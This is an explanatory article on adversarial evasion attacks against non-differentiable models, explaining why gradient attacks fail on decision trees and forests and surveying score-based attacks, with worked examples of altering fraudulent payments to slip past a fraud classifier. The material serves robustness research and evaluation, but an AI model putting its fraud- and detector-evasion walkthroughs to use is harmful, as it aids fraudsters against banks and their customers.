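# Adversarial attacks on non-differentiable models, and how the type of model limits the choice of attack

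## What does an attacker need from a model?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the model the victim. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the earliest known work to 1988 and notes that by 2004 researchers had shown how to get spam past linear filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently used gradients to produce adversarial examples.

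Most well-known attacks still use calculus to find which way to nudge each part of the input. They work well on neural networks but fail on decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, because the outputs of these models stay constant over whole regions of inputs and then jump. Attackers can fool such non-differentiable models with other methods, but the type of model limits which ones they can use. All of these attacks happen at prediction time, after the model has been trained. Tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate problem.

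Card fraud is an everyday example. Worldwide losses reached $33.41 billion in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Classifiers do most of the screening because nobody can check every payment by hand. A classifier receives each payment as a row of numbers, called features, and labels it fraudulent or legitimate. The fraudster wants a fraudulent payment to be labeled legitimate. In a simple example from *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), the model flags a payment of 100 euros but accepts the same payment at 101 euros.

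### The two problems

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ for the change that the attacker makes. The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for the size of the change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, set out two versions of the attacker's task. One asks for the smallest change that alters the label:

r = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

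The other fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and asks a yes-or-no question:

Is there a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y?

Anyone who can answer the yes-or-no question can also find r by binary search. If the answer is yes at ε = 0.4 and no at 0.2, the next value to test is 0.3, and so on until the interval is as narrow as needed. An exact answer is usually impractical to compute, because the problem is NP-complete for both common neural networks and tree ensembles (models that add up or average many decision trees). This means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the models grow. In practice, attackers accept a change that works, without a guarantee that it is the smallest.

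The two versions also lead to different measures of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines one as the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over inputs, and another as the average or median size of the smallest harmful change. A model can score well on one and poorly on the other, for instance if most inputs are far from the decision boundary and a few are very close to it.

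### How large is a change?

To speak of a "small" change, the attacker and the evaluator need a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

A fraud classifier might have only two features, the purchase amount in thousands of euros and the delivery time in units of ten days, both chosen by the buyer. Change A lowers the amount by 300 euros and delays delivery by four days. Change B lowers the amount by 500 euros and leaves the delivery time unchanged.

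| Norm | What it measures | A: (−0.3, +0.4) | B: (−0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one feature | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Which change is smaller depends on the norm. An L∞ budget of 0.45 allows A but not B, while an L0 budget of one feature allows B but not A. The L∞ norm is convenient because the permitted inputs form a box around x, within which each feature can change independently.

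For images, a norm roughly measures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner could make an image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which people can't see. Norms are a much worse measure for tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" is an L0 change of 1, yet it describes a different applicant, whom the bank may rightly refuse. In malware detection, the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still works as malware.

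An attacker also can't change every field. A fraudster can choose the amount but can't freely rewrite credit-bureau records or a platform's internal risk scores. Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of such limits by attacking a neural network trained on loan data. An ordinary attack left an average of 3.7 usable adversarial examples after they discarded the impossible records. With the same budget, a search that included the rules of the data and the limits on the attacker produced 2,832.3.

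Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. The loan data fit that argument once the attack follows the rules. A second dataset in *FraudBench*, of online payments, fits it less well, because restricting the attack to the fields a fraudster controls suppressed it.

### Following the gradient

A classifier's loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how far the model's output for input x is from the correct label y, where θ is the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. To choose that change, the attacker uses the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, which gives how steeply the loss rises as each feature increases.

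Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Every feature moves by the full L∞ budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

Logistic regression is simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose the two-feature fraud classifier computes a score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, where x₁ is the amount and x₂ is the delivery time. It converts the score to a probability of fraud, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and flags a payment when this probability exceeds one half, which happens when s is above zero. A fraudulent payment of 600 euros with three-day delivery is the point (0.6, 0.3).

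- The score is 1.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the probability of fraud is 0.55 and the classifier flags the payment. The loss for the correct label, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), is 0.60.
- The input gradient is −0.45 · (3, −2) = (−1.35, +0.90). Its signs are (−1, +1): ask for less money, accept slower delivery.
- With ε = 0.1 the new point is (0.5, 0.4), or 500 euros and four days.
- The score is now 1.5 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.3. The probability of fraud falls to 0.43, the loss rises to 0.85, and the payment goes through.

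The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 2. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for logistic regression, no other change within the L∞ budget does more damage. The score has to fall by more than 0.2 to flip the label, so the smallest harmful change is just above r = 0.2/5 = 0.04.

The same step does far more harm when there are more features. If there are n features and the average weight has magnitude m, the step moves the score by ε·m·n, while no single feature moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, on images with hundreds of pixels. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after one FGSM step with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because its changes to the score tend to cancel out. The gradient gives the right direction for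 every pixel at once, and FGSM uses only its signs, not its size.

A neural network's loss is curved, so a direction that is right at x may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

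xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. For an L∞ budget this just means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the whole run from other starting points, in case one run gets stuck.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack that relies only on input gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from neural networks, and they acknowledged that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods can't find. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the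 standard benchmark attack.

### What the attacker can get hold of

FGSM and PGD ask a lot of the attacker, who must be able to compute ∇ₓJ for any input. Many attackers have less to work with. From most to least, an attacker may have:

- input gradients, which take both the model's weights and a model for which the gradient exists;
- the internal structure, such as the layers of a network or the features and thresholds at which each tree splits;
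- scores: the attacker submits an input and gets back "55% fraud";
- labels: the attacker submits an input and gets back only "approved" or "declined";
- data similar to the victim's training data, and no contact with the victim before the attack.

An attack that uses either of the first two is a white-box attack. Attacks through scores or labels are black-box attacks, and NIST calls them the most practical kind, since they use the same interface as ordinary users. Their main drawback is the number of queries they need, although recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000. Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture of a network but not its weights.

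An attacker who has only similar data can train a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the adversarial examples transfer, meaning they also fool the victim. Researchers used a substitute to get past Proofpoint's commercial email filter. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that credit-card fraud models are also susceptible to transferred attacks.

Some real attackers use none of this. NIST cites a study that examined 4,600 samples a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. Evaluators can't count on attackers using such simple methods. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the system works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century.

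### Hidden gradients and missing gradients

Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022) observe in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* that gradient attacks assume the attacker has full access to the model and the model is differentiable. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, and which one fails matters a great deal for the choice of attack.

An attacker can lack a useful input gradient because of limited access or because of the type of model. A customer using a bank's payment interface cannot see the input gradient of the neural network behind it, but could compute it if the model's files leaked. A random forest's input gradient is zero almost everywhere, even when the attacker has the whole model on their own laptop.

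| | The model has a usable input gradient | The model has none |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sees the internals | Follow the gradient with FGSM or PGD | Search the structure, or build a smooth approximation of it |
| The attacker sees only outputs | Estimate the gradient from queries, or attack a substitute | Search by queries that do not depend on local slopes, or attack a substitute |

An attacker can recover part of a hidden gradient. In the fraud example, suppose an attacker who can read the score s raises the amount by 0.01 and sees s rise by 0.03. The first weight is then 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. On a forest, the same small step usually leaves the score unchanged because it crosses no threshold. But an attacker who has the forest itself can read every threshold, which is more useful than a slope for finding the nearest point where the label changes.

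The two columns share some attacks. Several label-only attacks were developed for neural networks whose internals the attacker could not see, and they need only the model's predicted labels for inputs the attacker chooses. Chen and colleagues note that these attacks therefore also apply to trees.

### What a result proves

A successful attack proves an upper bound on r, the size of the smallest harmful change. If a change of size 0.1 flips the label, then r is at most 0.1. The FGSM step on the fraud classifier gave this bound, although the true value of r was 0.04. A stronger attack would have reduced the bound.

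Verification proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance of x, which gives a lower bound on r. If a verifier rules out every change up to 0.03 and an attack succeeds at 0.1, then r is between 0.03 and 0.1. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes the same pair of bounds for Lp norms in general. For logistic regression the two bounds are equal, because r can be calculated exactly in one line. For large networks and ensembles there is often a gap between them, and narrowing it requires better attacks or verifiers.

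A failed attack gives no bound on a model's robustness, because adversarial examples may be absent or the search may have been poor. Defensive distillation, which retrains a neural network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks, so the earlier attacks had missed examples that existed. Carlini and colleagues warn more generally of gradient masking, in which gradients are misleading or vanish even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

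An evaluator can make this mistake with a non-differentiable model even when there is no defence. Zeng and colleagues included XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, in their fraud benchmark, along with a variant of PGD for tabular data. They did not count the attack's results on XGBoost as estimates of robustness, because it had no gradient to follow on the trees. Instead, they judged the tree model mainly by black-box attacks.

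## Why do gradient-based attacks fail on some models and not on others?

FGSM and PGD compute each step from the sign of the input gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so when a model's gradient is zero, as it is for a decision tree, the step leaves the input unchanged.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree classifies an input through a chain of threshold tests. Each interior node checks whether one feature is above a fixed number, for instance whether an amount is above 500 euros, and sends the input left or right. The leaf it reaches holds a fixed prediction, which can be a label, a probability or a number such as +1.

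Training chooses a decision tree's tests greedily, starting from the top. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which the algorithm scores the possible features and thresholds at each node and keeps the best pair. One common score uses Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. Suppose a node holds ten payments, four of them fraudulent. Its impurity is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. A test on the amount sends the four fraudulent payments and one legitimate one to the right, and the other five legitimate ones to the left. The right side has an impurity of 0.32 and the left side 0, which averages to 0.16, so the test removes two thirds of the impurity. The algorithm does not need to calculate how the prediction would change if an amount rose by one cent.

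A single tree is easy to read but often inaccurate, so practitioners combine many. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and averages their predictions. Boosting adds up the trees' outputs and trains each new tree to correct the errors of the sum so far. Boosted trees are popular because they work well on tables of data. Of the 29 winning solutions that the contest site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used the boosted-tree software XGBoost, according to Chen and colleagues.

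### Three trees and a gradient of zero

A model of three trees, each with a single test, is small enough to work out in full. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, and adds up three outputs:

- Tree 1 gives +1 if x₁ is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +1 if x₂ is above 0.4, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives +0.5 if x₁ is above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise.

A positive sum means class A, and a negative one class B. The three thresholds cut the input space into six rectangles, and the sum has one value in each:

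| | x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 < x₁ ≤ 0.7 | x₁ > 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₂ > 0.4** | −0.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| **x₂ ≤ 0.4** | −2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A function of this kind is piecewise constant. The input (0.3, 0.3) has a sum of −2.5 and belongs to class B. The attacker wants class A and computes the derivative with respect to x₁, which is the limit of

(s(x₁ + h, x₂) − s(x₁, x₂)) / h

as h shrinks to zero. The nearest threshold for x₁ is 0.2 away. For any h smaller than that, the two sums are equal and the fraction is exactly zero. The same holds for x₂, whose threshold is 0.1 away. Measuring the slope with small test steps, known as finite differences, fails for the same reason unless a step happens to cross a threshold.

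A different loss function can't fix this. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a feature equals the slope of the loss with respect to the sum times the slope of the sum with respect to the feature. With the logistic loss from the fraud example and B as the correct label, the first factor is 0.076 at (0.3, 0.3), but the second is 0, so the product is 0.

FGSM therefore returns (0.3, 0.3) unchanged, whatever the budget. But (0.51, 0.41) has a sum of +1.5 and is class A, so an L∞ change of just over 0.2 is enough. An attacker who can read the three thresholds will find such a change in seconds. If the attacker may change only one feature, raising x₁ to just above 0.7 also works.

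PGD does slightly better because it starts at a random point, which has a 3% chance of landing in class A when ε = 0.25. Otherwise, the gradient is zero there too, and the later steps don't improve on the starting point. PGD is therefore guessing at random, which can work with two features and many restarts. But if ten features must each cross a threshold, and each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, a random start succeeds once in ten billion tries.

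Adding trees to a forest makes the jumps in its average vote smaller, but the derivative between jumps is still zero. In a forest of 200 trees that each vote 0 or 1, crossing a threshold that flips one tree's vote changes the average by 0.005. A plot of the average may therefore look smooth even though it is piecewise constant.

Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that trees are safer than neural networks. They trained XGBoost models with 200 trees on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, and a label-only attack fooled the models with changes that look like imperceptible noise.

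### Undefined, zero and misleading gradients

The word "non-differentiable" can be confusing, because most neural networks aren't differentiable everywhere either. Many use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), whose slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. It has no slope at z = 0, where its graph has a corner.

A corner does little harm to an attack. Take a tiny network with two such units:

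s = 4 · max(0, x₁ − 0.2) + 2 · max(0, x₂ − 0.1) − 1

At (0.3, 0.3) the score is −0.2 and the gradient is (4, 2). An FGSM step with ε = 0.05 moves the input to (0.35, 0.35), where the score is +0.1 and the label has changed. The gradient is undefined only where x₁ is exactly 0.2 or x₂ is exactly 0.1. Inputs rarely fall on those lines, and software uses a preset slope when they do. The score is also flat where x₁ is below 0.2 and x₂ is below 0.1, because both units are off. Large networks have many more units, and at a typical input some of them are on.

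A tree model's gradient is undefined at its thresholds, just as a ReLU network's is at its corners. An attack can usually follow the slope on either side of a ReLU corner, but the slope on both sides of a tree's threshold is zero.

A gradient can also exist, have a healthy size and be wrong. Consider a score with one feature and a fine ripple on top of a steady rise:

g(x) = x + 0.05 · sin(100x)

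The model predicts class A when g is above 0.5. Overall, g rises with x, but its slope is 1 + 5 · cos(100x), which is negative for about 44% of inputs. At x = 0.35 the slope is −3.5, so FGSM lowers x to try to raise g. With ε = 0.25, this moves x to 0.10, where g is only 0.07. Raising x to 0.60 instead would have brought g to 0.58 and changed the prediction to class A. PGD with small steps gets stuck at the nearest local maximum of g.

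Large weights can also hide a useful gradient. Multiplying every weight of the logistic-regression fraud classifier by 1,000 doesn't change the sign of the score, so the labels stay the same and the smallest harmful change is still 0.04. But the score of the example payment rises from 0.2 to 200, and a computer rounds the probability of fraud to exactly 1. The computed loss and its gradient are then zero, so FGSM doesn't change the payment. The attacker can avoid this problem by following the gradient of the score instead of the loss. That gradient is (3000, −2000), which gives the same direction as before. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defences, recommends using such raw scores, called logits, rather than probabilities for this kind of attack. Using raw scores doesn't help on trees, because their raw score is flat too.

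Both the ripple and the large weights are forms of gradient masking. An attacker can smooth out the ripple by averaging gradients over a neighbourhood, and can get around the rounding caused by large weights by choosing a different output. Averaging exact gradients doesn't help against a tree model, because they are all zero.

Gradient attacks can also do badly on a suitable model when they are poorly configured. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects phishing addresses. They measured its average accuracy as the L∞ budget grew from 0 to 0.3, so a lower value means a stronger attack. FGSM brought the average down to 0.610 and PGD only to 0.725, although PGD should be stronger. Their PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM used the full budget. By varying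 the step size, they traced the unexpected ranking to that setting rather than to a problem with the network's gradient.

### What the "gradient" in gradient boosting means

XGBoost and similar programs use gradients to train a model, but these don't give an attacker gradients to follow in the finished model. They are derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's predictions, whereas a gradient-based attack needs derivatives with respect to the input.

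Let F be the sum of the trees built so far. For each training example, the algorithm computes how fast the loss would fall if F's output for that example went up a little. With the logistic loss, this value is the correct label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) minus the predicted probability. If F starts at 0 for every payment, each predicted probability is 0.5, so a fraudulent payment gets the value +0.5 and a legitimate one gets −0.5. The algorithm trains a new tree to predict these values from the features, adds a fraction of its output to F, and repeats.

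Boosting works with any differentiable loss, as Chen and colleagues note of the original method. The loss has to be differentiable with respect to the model's output F, but F doesn't have to be differentiable with respect to the features. In the three-tree example, boosting would use only the derivative of the loss with respect to F, which is 0.076. FGSM fails there because it multiplies this by the derivative of F with respect to the features, which is 0.

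### When the input can't follow the gradient

Gradient steps can fail even on a differentiable model if its inputs can't change by small amounts, such as a merchant's category. Models often store the category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so that with the categories electronics, grocery and travel, an electronics shop is (1, 0, 0). Suppose a linear fraud model gives the three categories weights of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3. With ε = 0.1, an FGSM step to lower the score produces (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which doesn't match any category. Rounding to the nearest valid category gives electronics again.

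The attacker can still use the gradient to choose between whole swaps. Moving from electronics to grocery changes the score by −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7, and moving to travel changes it by −0.9, so the attacker should try grocery first. These figures are exact for a linear model but are estimates for a neural network, where the attacker needs to run the model on each swap to check it.

Numbering the categories creates a similar problem. In one dataset, Rajhans and Khawarev replaced the names of network protocols, services and connection states with integers. The model will accept a value halfway between two protocols, but no real connection has such a value.

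Other systems put a non-differentiable program in front of the model. A malware detector might count the functions that a file imports and pass those counts to a neural network. The network's gradient can show which counts to raise or lower, but not which bytes of the file to edit. The attacker has to find an edit that changes the counts in the right direction and still lets the file run, such as adding an import that the program never uses.

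Rounding has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the fraud system rounds amounts to the nearest 100 euros before its linear model sees them, the derivative at 600 euros is zero. Lowering the amount to 549 euros still works, because it rounds to 500 and the score falls to −0.1. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing which direction to change the amount, then apply it when testing the result.

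### Linear models: the exact answer

Linear models are the easiest to attack. A linear classifier computes s = w · x + b, where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w · x is the sum of each feature in x multiplied by its weight. The sign of s gives the label. The gradient of s with respect to x is w everywhere, so the direction of attack stays the same as the input changes, and the attacker can calculate the smallest change that flips the label without a search.

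A change δ moves the score by w · δ. To bring the score to zero, it needs w · δ = −s. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far a change of a given L2 size can move the score:

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂

Any δ that reaches the boundary must therefore have an L2 size of at least |s| / ‖w‖₂. The change δ = −s · w / ‖w‖₂² reaches the boundary and has exactly that size, so it is the smallest change that works.

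For the L∞ norm, the corresponding limit is

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞

because each feature can contribute at most its absolute weight times the largest change. The smallest L∞ change therefore has size |s| / ‖w‖₁, and an FGSM step with that budget achieves it. For the L1 norm, the best plan is to spend everything on the feature with the largest weight.

The fraud classifier has w = (3, −2), and the example payment has s = 0.2. The three norms give three different payments, each exactly on the boundary:

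| Norm | Smallest size | Change to the amount | Change to the delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.2 / 5 = 0.040 | 40 euros less | 0.4 days more |
| L2 | 0.2 / √13 = 0.055 | 46 euros less | 0.3 days more |
| L1 | 0.2 / 3 = 0.067 | 67 euros less | none |

If the attacker can't change a feature, its weight drops out of the formula. A fraudster who controls only the delivery time needs to change it by 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, or one day. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each wrong class and takes the smallest result. Each calculation uses the difference in scores and the difference in weights between the wrong class and the correct one.

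*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn et al., 2018) describes a version of FGSM that raises ε in fixed steps until the label changes. On a linear model with two classes, this attack ends within one step of the exact L∞ answer without using the formulas above.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) picks the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. The linear version has the same form as above, and the same formulas apply. A kernel SVM can draw curved boundaries. It compares the input with a selection of training examples, called support vectors, and adds up the results:

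s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here xᵢ is a support vector, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), αᵢ is a positive weight from training, and K is the kernel, a measure of similarity. A popular choice is the radial basis function, K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls. Differentiating gives

∇ₓs = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) (xᵢ − x)

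Each term of the gradient points along the line between the input and one support vector. To raise the score, the attack moves the input towards the positive support vectors and away from the negative ones. Nearby support vectors usually have the most influence on the direction.

Suppose there is one positive support vector at (0.6, 0.6) and one negative at (0.2, 0.2), with both weights equal to 1, b = 0 and γ = 5. The input (0.3, 0.3) is close to the negative one. Its kernel values are 0.41 with the positive vector and 0.90 with the negative, so the score is about −0.50. The gradient of the score is (2.1, 2.1). An FGSM step with ε = 0.11 moves the input to (0.41, 0.41), where the score is +0.05 and the label has changed. FGSM failed from the same starting point on the three trees.

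Biggio and colleagues attacked SVMs with gradients in 2013. Their method can fail when the SVM uses an RBF kernel, because far from every support vector, all the kernel values are close to zero and so is the gradient. A larger γ brings these flat areas closer to the support vectors. PGD can still move there if it steps by the gradient's sign, unless the gradient is so small that it rounds to zero.

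### Neural networks, soft trees and transformers

An attacker computes a neural network's input gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. Training uses the same method to compute the gradient for the weights, and the attacker extends it to the input.

A soft tree's tests change gradually from −1 to +1 instead of switching at the threshold, as a hard tree's tests do. The attacked version of the three-tree model could use tanh((x − t) / 2T) for a test with threshold t, where T sets the width of the transition. With T = 0.1, the score at (0.3, 0.3) is −1.7 and the gradient is (2.3, 3.9). FGSM with ε = 0.21 moves the input to (0.51, 0.51), which is class A for the soft trees and happens to be class A for the hard ones too.

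Softening the tests helps a gradient-based attack only if they are soft enough. With T = 0.001, the model is nearly the same as the hard one, and both slopes at (0.3, 0.3) are below 10⁻⁴⁰. The formula is differentiable everywhere, but in practice these slopes are too small to guide the attack.

Transformers for tabular data are neural networks that turn each feature into a list of numbers and then learn how the features relate to one another. An attacker can compute ordinary gradients for numerical features such as the amount. For a categorical feature, the gradient stops at the list of numbers that represents the category, so the attacker again has to rank possible swaps.

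### Models with nothing to follow

Random forests and boosted trees have the same flat output surface as the hard trees they combine. Rule lists also have a flat output surface. A rule list is a chain of if–then statements, such as "if the amount is above 900 euros and the account is under a week old, flag the payment", and its answer stays the same until a change in the input alters whether a condition is met. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes its label from the closest training examples, so the label stays the same until other examples become the closest.

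Gradient-based attacks can fail on an ensemble of differentiable models if the ensemble decides by majority vote. Suppose three logistic regressions estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent as 0.55, 0.52 and 0.30. Each votes for fraud if its probability is above one half, so the payment is classified as fraud by two votes to one. A tiny change to the payment doesn't change any of the votes, so the derivative of the result is zero. An attacker with access to the individual models can instead follow the second model's gradient until its probability drops below one half. Averaging the probabilities would give the ensemble a usable gradient, but it would also change the verdict in this example, since the average is 0.46.

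| Victim | Input gradient | What FGSM and PGD do |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, linear SVM | Same direction everywhere | One step finds the best L∞ change |
| Kernel SVM with a smooth kernel | Useful near the support vectors | Usually work, may stall far away |
| Neural network | Useful at most inputs unless masked | Work |
| Soft trees | Useful if the tests are gradual | Work, then stall as the tests harden |
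| Tabular transformer | Useful for numerical features | Work on numbers, can only rank swaps of categories |
| Hard tree, random forest, boosted trees | Zero almost everywhere | Stay at the starting point |
| Rule list, nearest neighbours | Predicted label is flat between borders | Stay at the starting point |
| Hard vote | Zero, even if the members have gradients | Fail on the vote, may work on the members |

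A program's name doesn't always determine where a model belongs in this table. XGBoost can fit a linear model, which has an ordinary gradient, instead of trees. LightGBM can put a linear formula in each leaf, so the output has a slope inside each region, but that slope doesn't reflect the jump at the next threshold and may point away from it.

### How a software library enforces the rules

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has code that checks whether an attack can be used on a given model. The user first puts a trained model into a wrapper, an object that gives models from different libraries the same set of functions. Each attack in the toolbox's `art.attacks` module has a list of requirements, called `estimator_requirements`. The function `is_estimator_valid` returns true if the wrapper meets those requirements.

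The requirements refer to mixins, small classes that add functions to a wrapper. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox defines the main ones in its *art.estimators* module. `LossGradientsMixin` marks a wrapper with a `loss_gradient` function, which returns ∇ₓJ for any input. According to the documentation, such a model can be combined with white-box attacks. `ClassGradientsMixin` covers attacks that need a separate derivative for each class. `DecisionTreeMixin` marks a wrapper with a `get_trees` function, which returns every tree in the model. In the documentation, "white-box" has a narrow sense, since an attack that reads a forest's thresholds also uses the model's internals but needs no gradient.

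The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* module has wrappers for scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. Only two of them supply gradients:

| scikit-learn model | Gradient functions | Access to the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | – |
| SVM, linear or kernel | Yes | – |
| Single decision tree, single extra tree | No | Feature, threshold and children of each node |
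| Random forest, extra trees, gradient boosting | No | `get_trees` |
| AdaBoost, bagging | No | None through the wrapper |

Extra trees are a variant of random forests that chooses split thresholds more randomly. AdaBoost is an early boosting method, and bagging trains copies of a model on random samples of the data. Scikit-learn uses trees for both by default.

The toolbox also supports XGBoost and LightGBM. Their standard models are sums of hard trees, so even a wrapper with a `loss_gradient` function would return only zeros. Attacks that need only predictions can still be used. For these, the user can build a `BlackBoxClassifier` from any function that takes inputs and returns predicted classes.

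A wrapper can also supply an estimated gradient. Nicolae and colleagues describe one that computes the estimate from a set number of predictions, so that a gradient-based attack can run without true gradients. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, uses another library, AdverTorch, to do this for an XGBoost model with 50 trees. The attack can make progress only if the inputs used for the estimate cross some of the model's thresholds.

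The compatibility check tests which functions a wrapper has, which doesn't always show whether the model has a useful gradient. If a user bags logistic regressions instead of trees, the averaged probability has a useful gradient, but the bagging wrapper has no function that returns it. The fraud classifier with its weights multiplied by 1,000 passes the check because it is a logistic regression, but it has no useful gradient, so FGSM runs without an error message and returns the original payment.

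## Which attacks need only the model's scores?

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradient may still be able to read its scores, such as the "55% fraud" that a payment classifier returns. The attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing scores at nearby inputs, then follow it as FGSM or PGD would. The attacker can also try changes to the input and keep the ones that improve the score, without estimating a gradient. Both approaches run on any model that returns scores, including trees. But an estimated gradient can be zero on a tree for the same reason as the exact one, so a black-box attack may still depend on the model being smooth.

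### ZOO: one feature at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the slope for each feature by moving that feature a little way up and a little way down:

ĝᵢ = (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here s is the score, h is the step size, and adding h·eᵢ changes only feature i, by h. This formula is a symmetric difference. A forward difference instead subtracts s(x) from s(x + h·eᵢ) and divides by h. ZOO is short for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

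ZOO takes the log of the model's probability for the correct class, subtracts the log of its probability for the most likely other class, and tries to push the result below zero. For a payment with a 55% probability of fraud, this gives log 0.55 − log 0.45 = 0.2, which is the raw score that the logistic regression computed before converting it to a probability. The logs help because a well-trained network often puts nearly all of its probability on one class.

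The main problem is the number of queries. A symmetric difference takes two queries per feature, so a table with 48 features needs 96 queries for one gradient. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values and needs 536,406. ZOO avoids estimating the full gradient by picking features at random, 128 at a time in the experiments, and updating only those. Against a large image classifier, Chen and colleagues also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image. They fooled the classifier on 88.9% of 150 images, with up to 192,000 slope estimates per image.

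Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments. This suits a neural network, whose score usually changes a little with every small step, but it suits trees poorly. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and has 100 evenly spaced thresholds, the interval from x − h to x + h contains a threshold only about 2% of the time. They write that ZOO can in principle attack other classifiers with the same inputs and outputs, and it does run on them, but the convergence results they cite for this type of method assume a smooth function.

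### SPSA and NES: random directions

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every feature at once. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1 and computes

ĝ = v · (s(x + h·v) − s(x − h·v)) / 2h

As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, this takes two queries however many features there are. The price is noise, because a single difference has to stand in for all the slopes. The two-feature fraud classifier, s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, shows how the noise averages out:

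- With v = (1, 1), the estimate is (1, 1), which has the wrong sign for the second feature.
- With v = (1, −1), the estimate is (5, −5), which has the right signs but the wrong sizes.
- The average of the two is (3, −2), the exact gradient.

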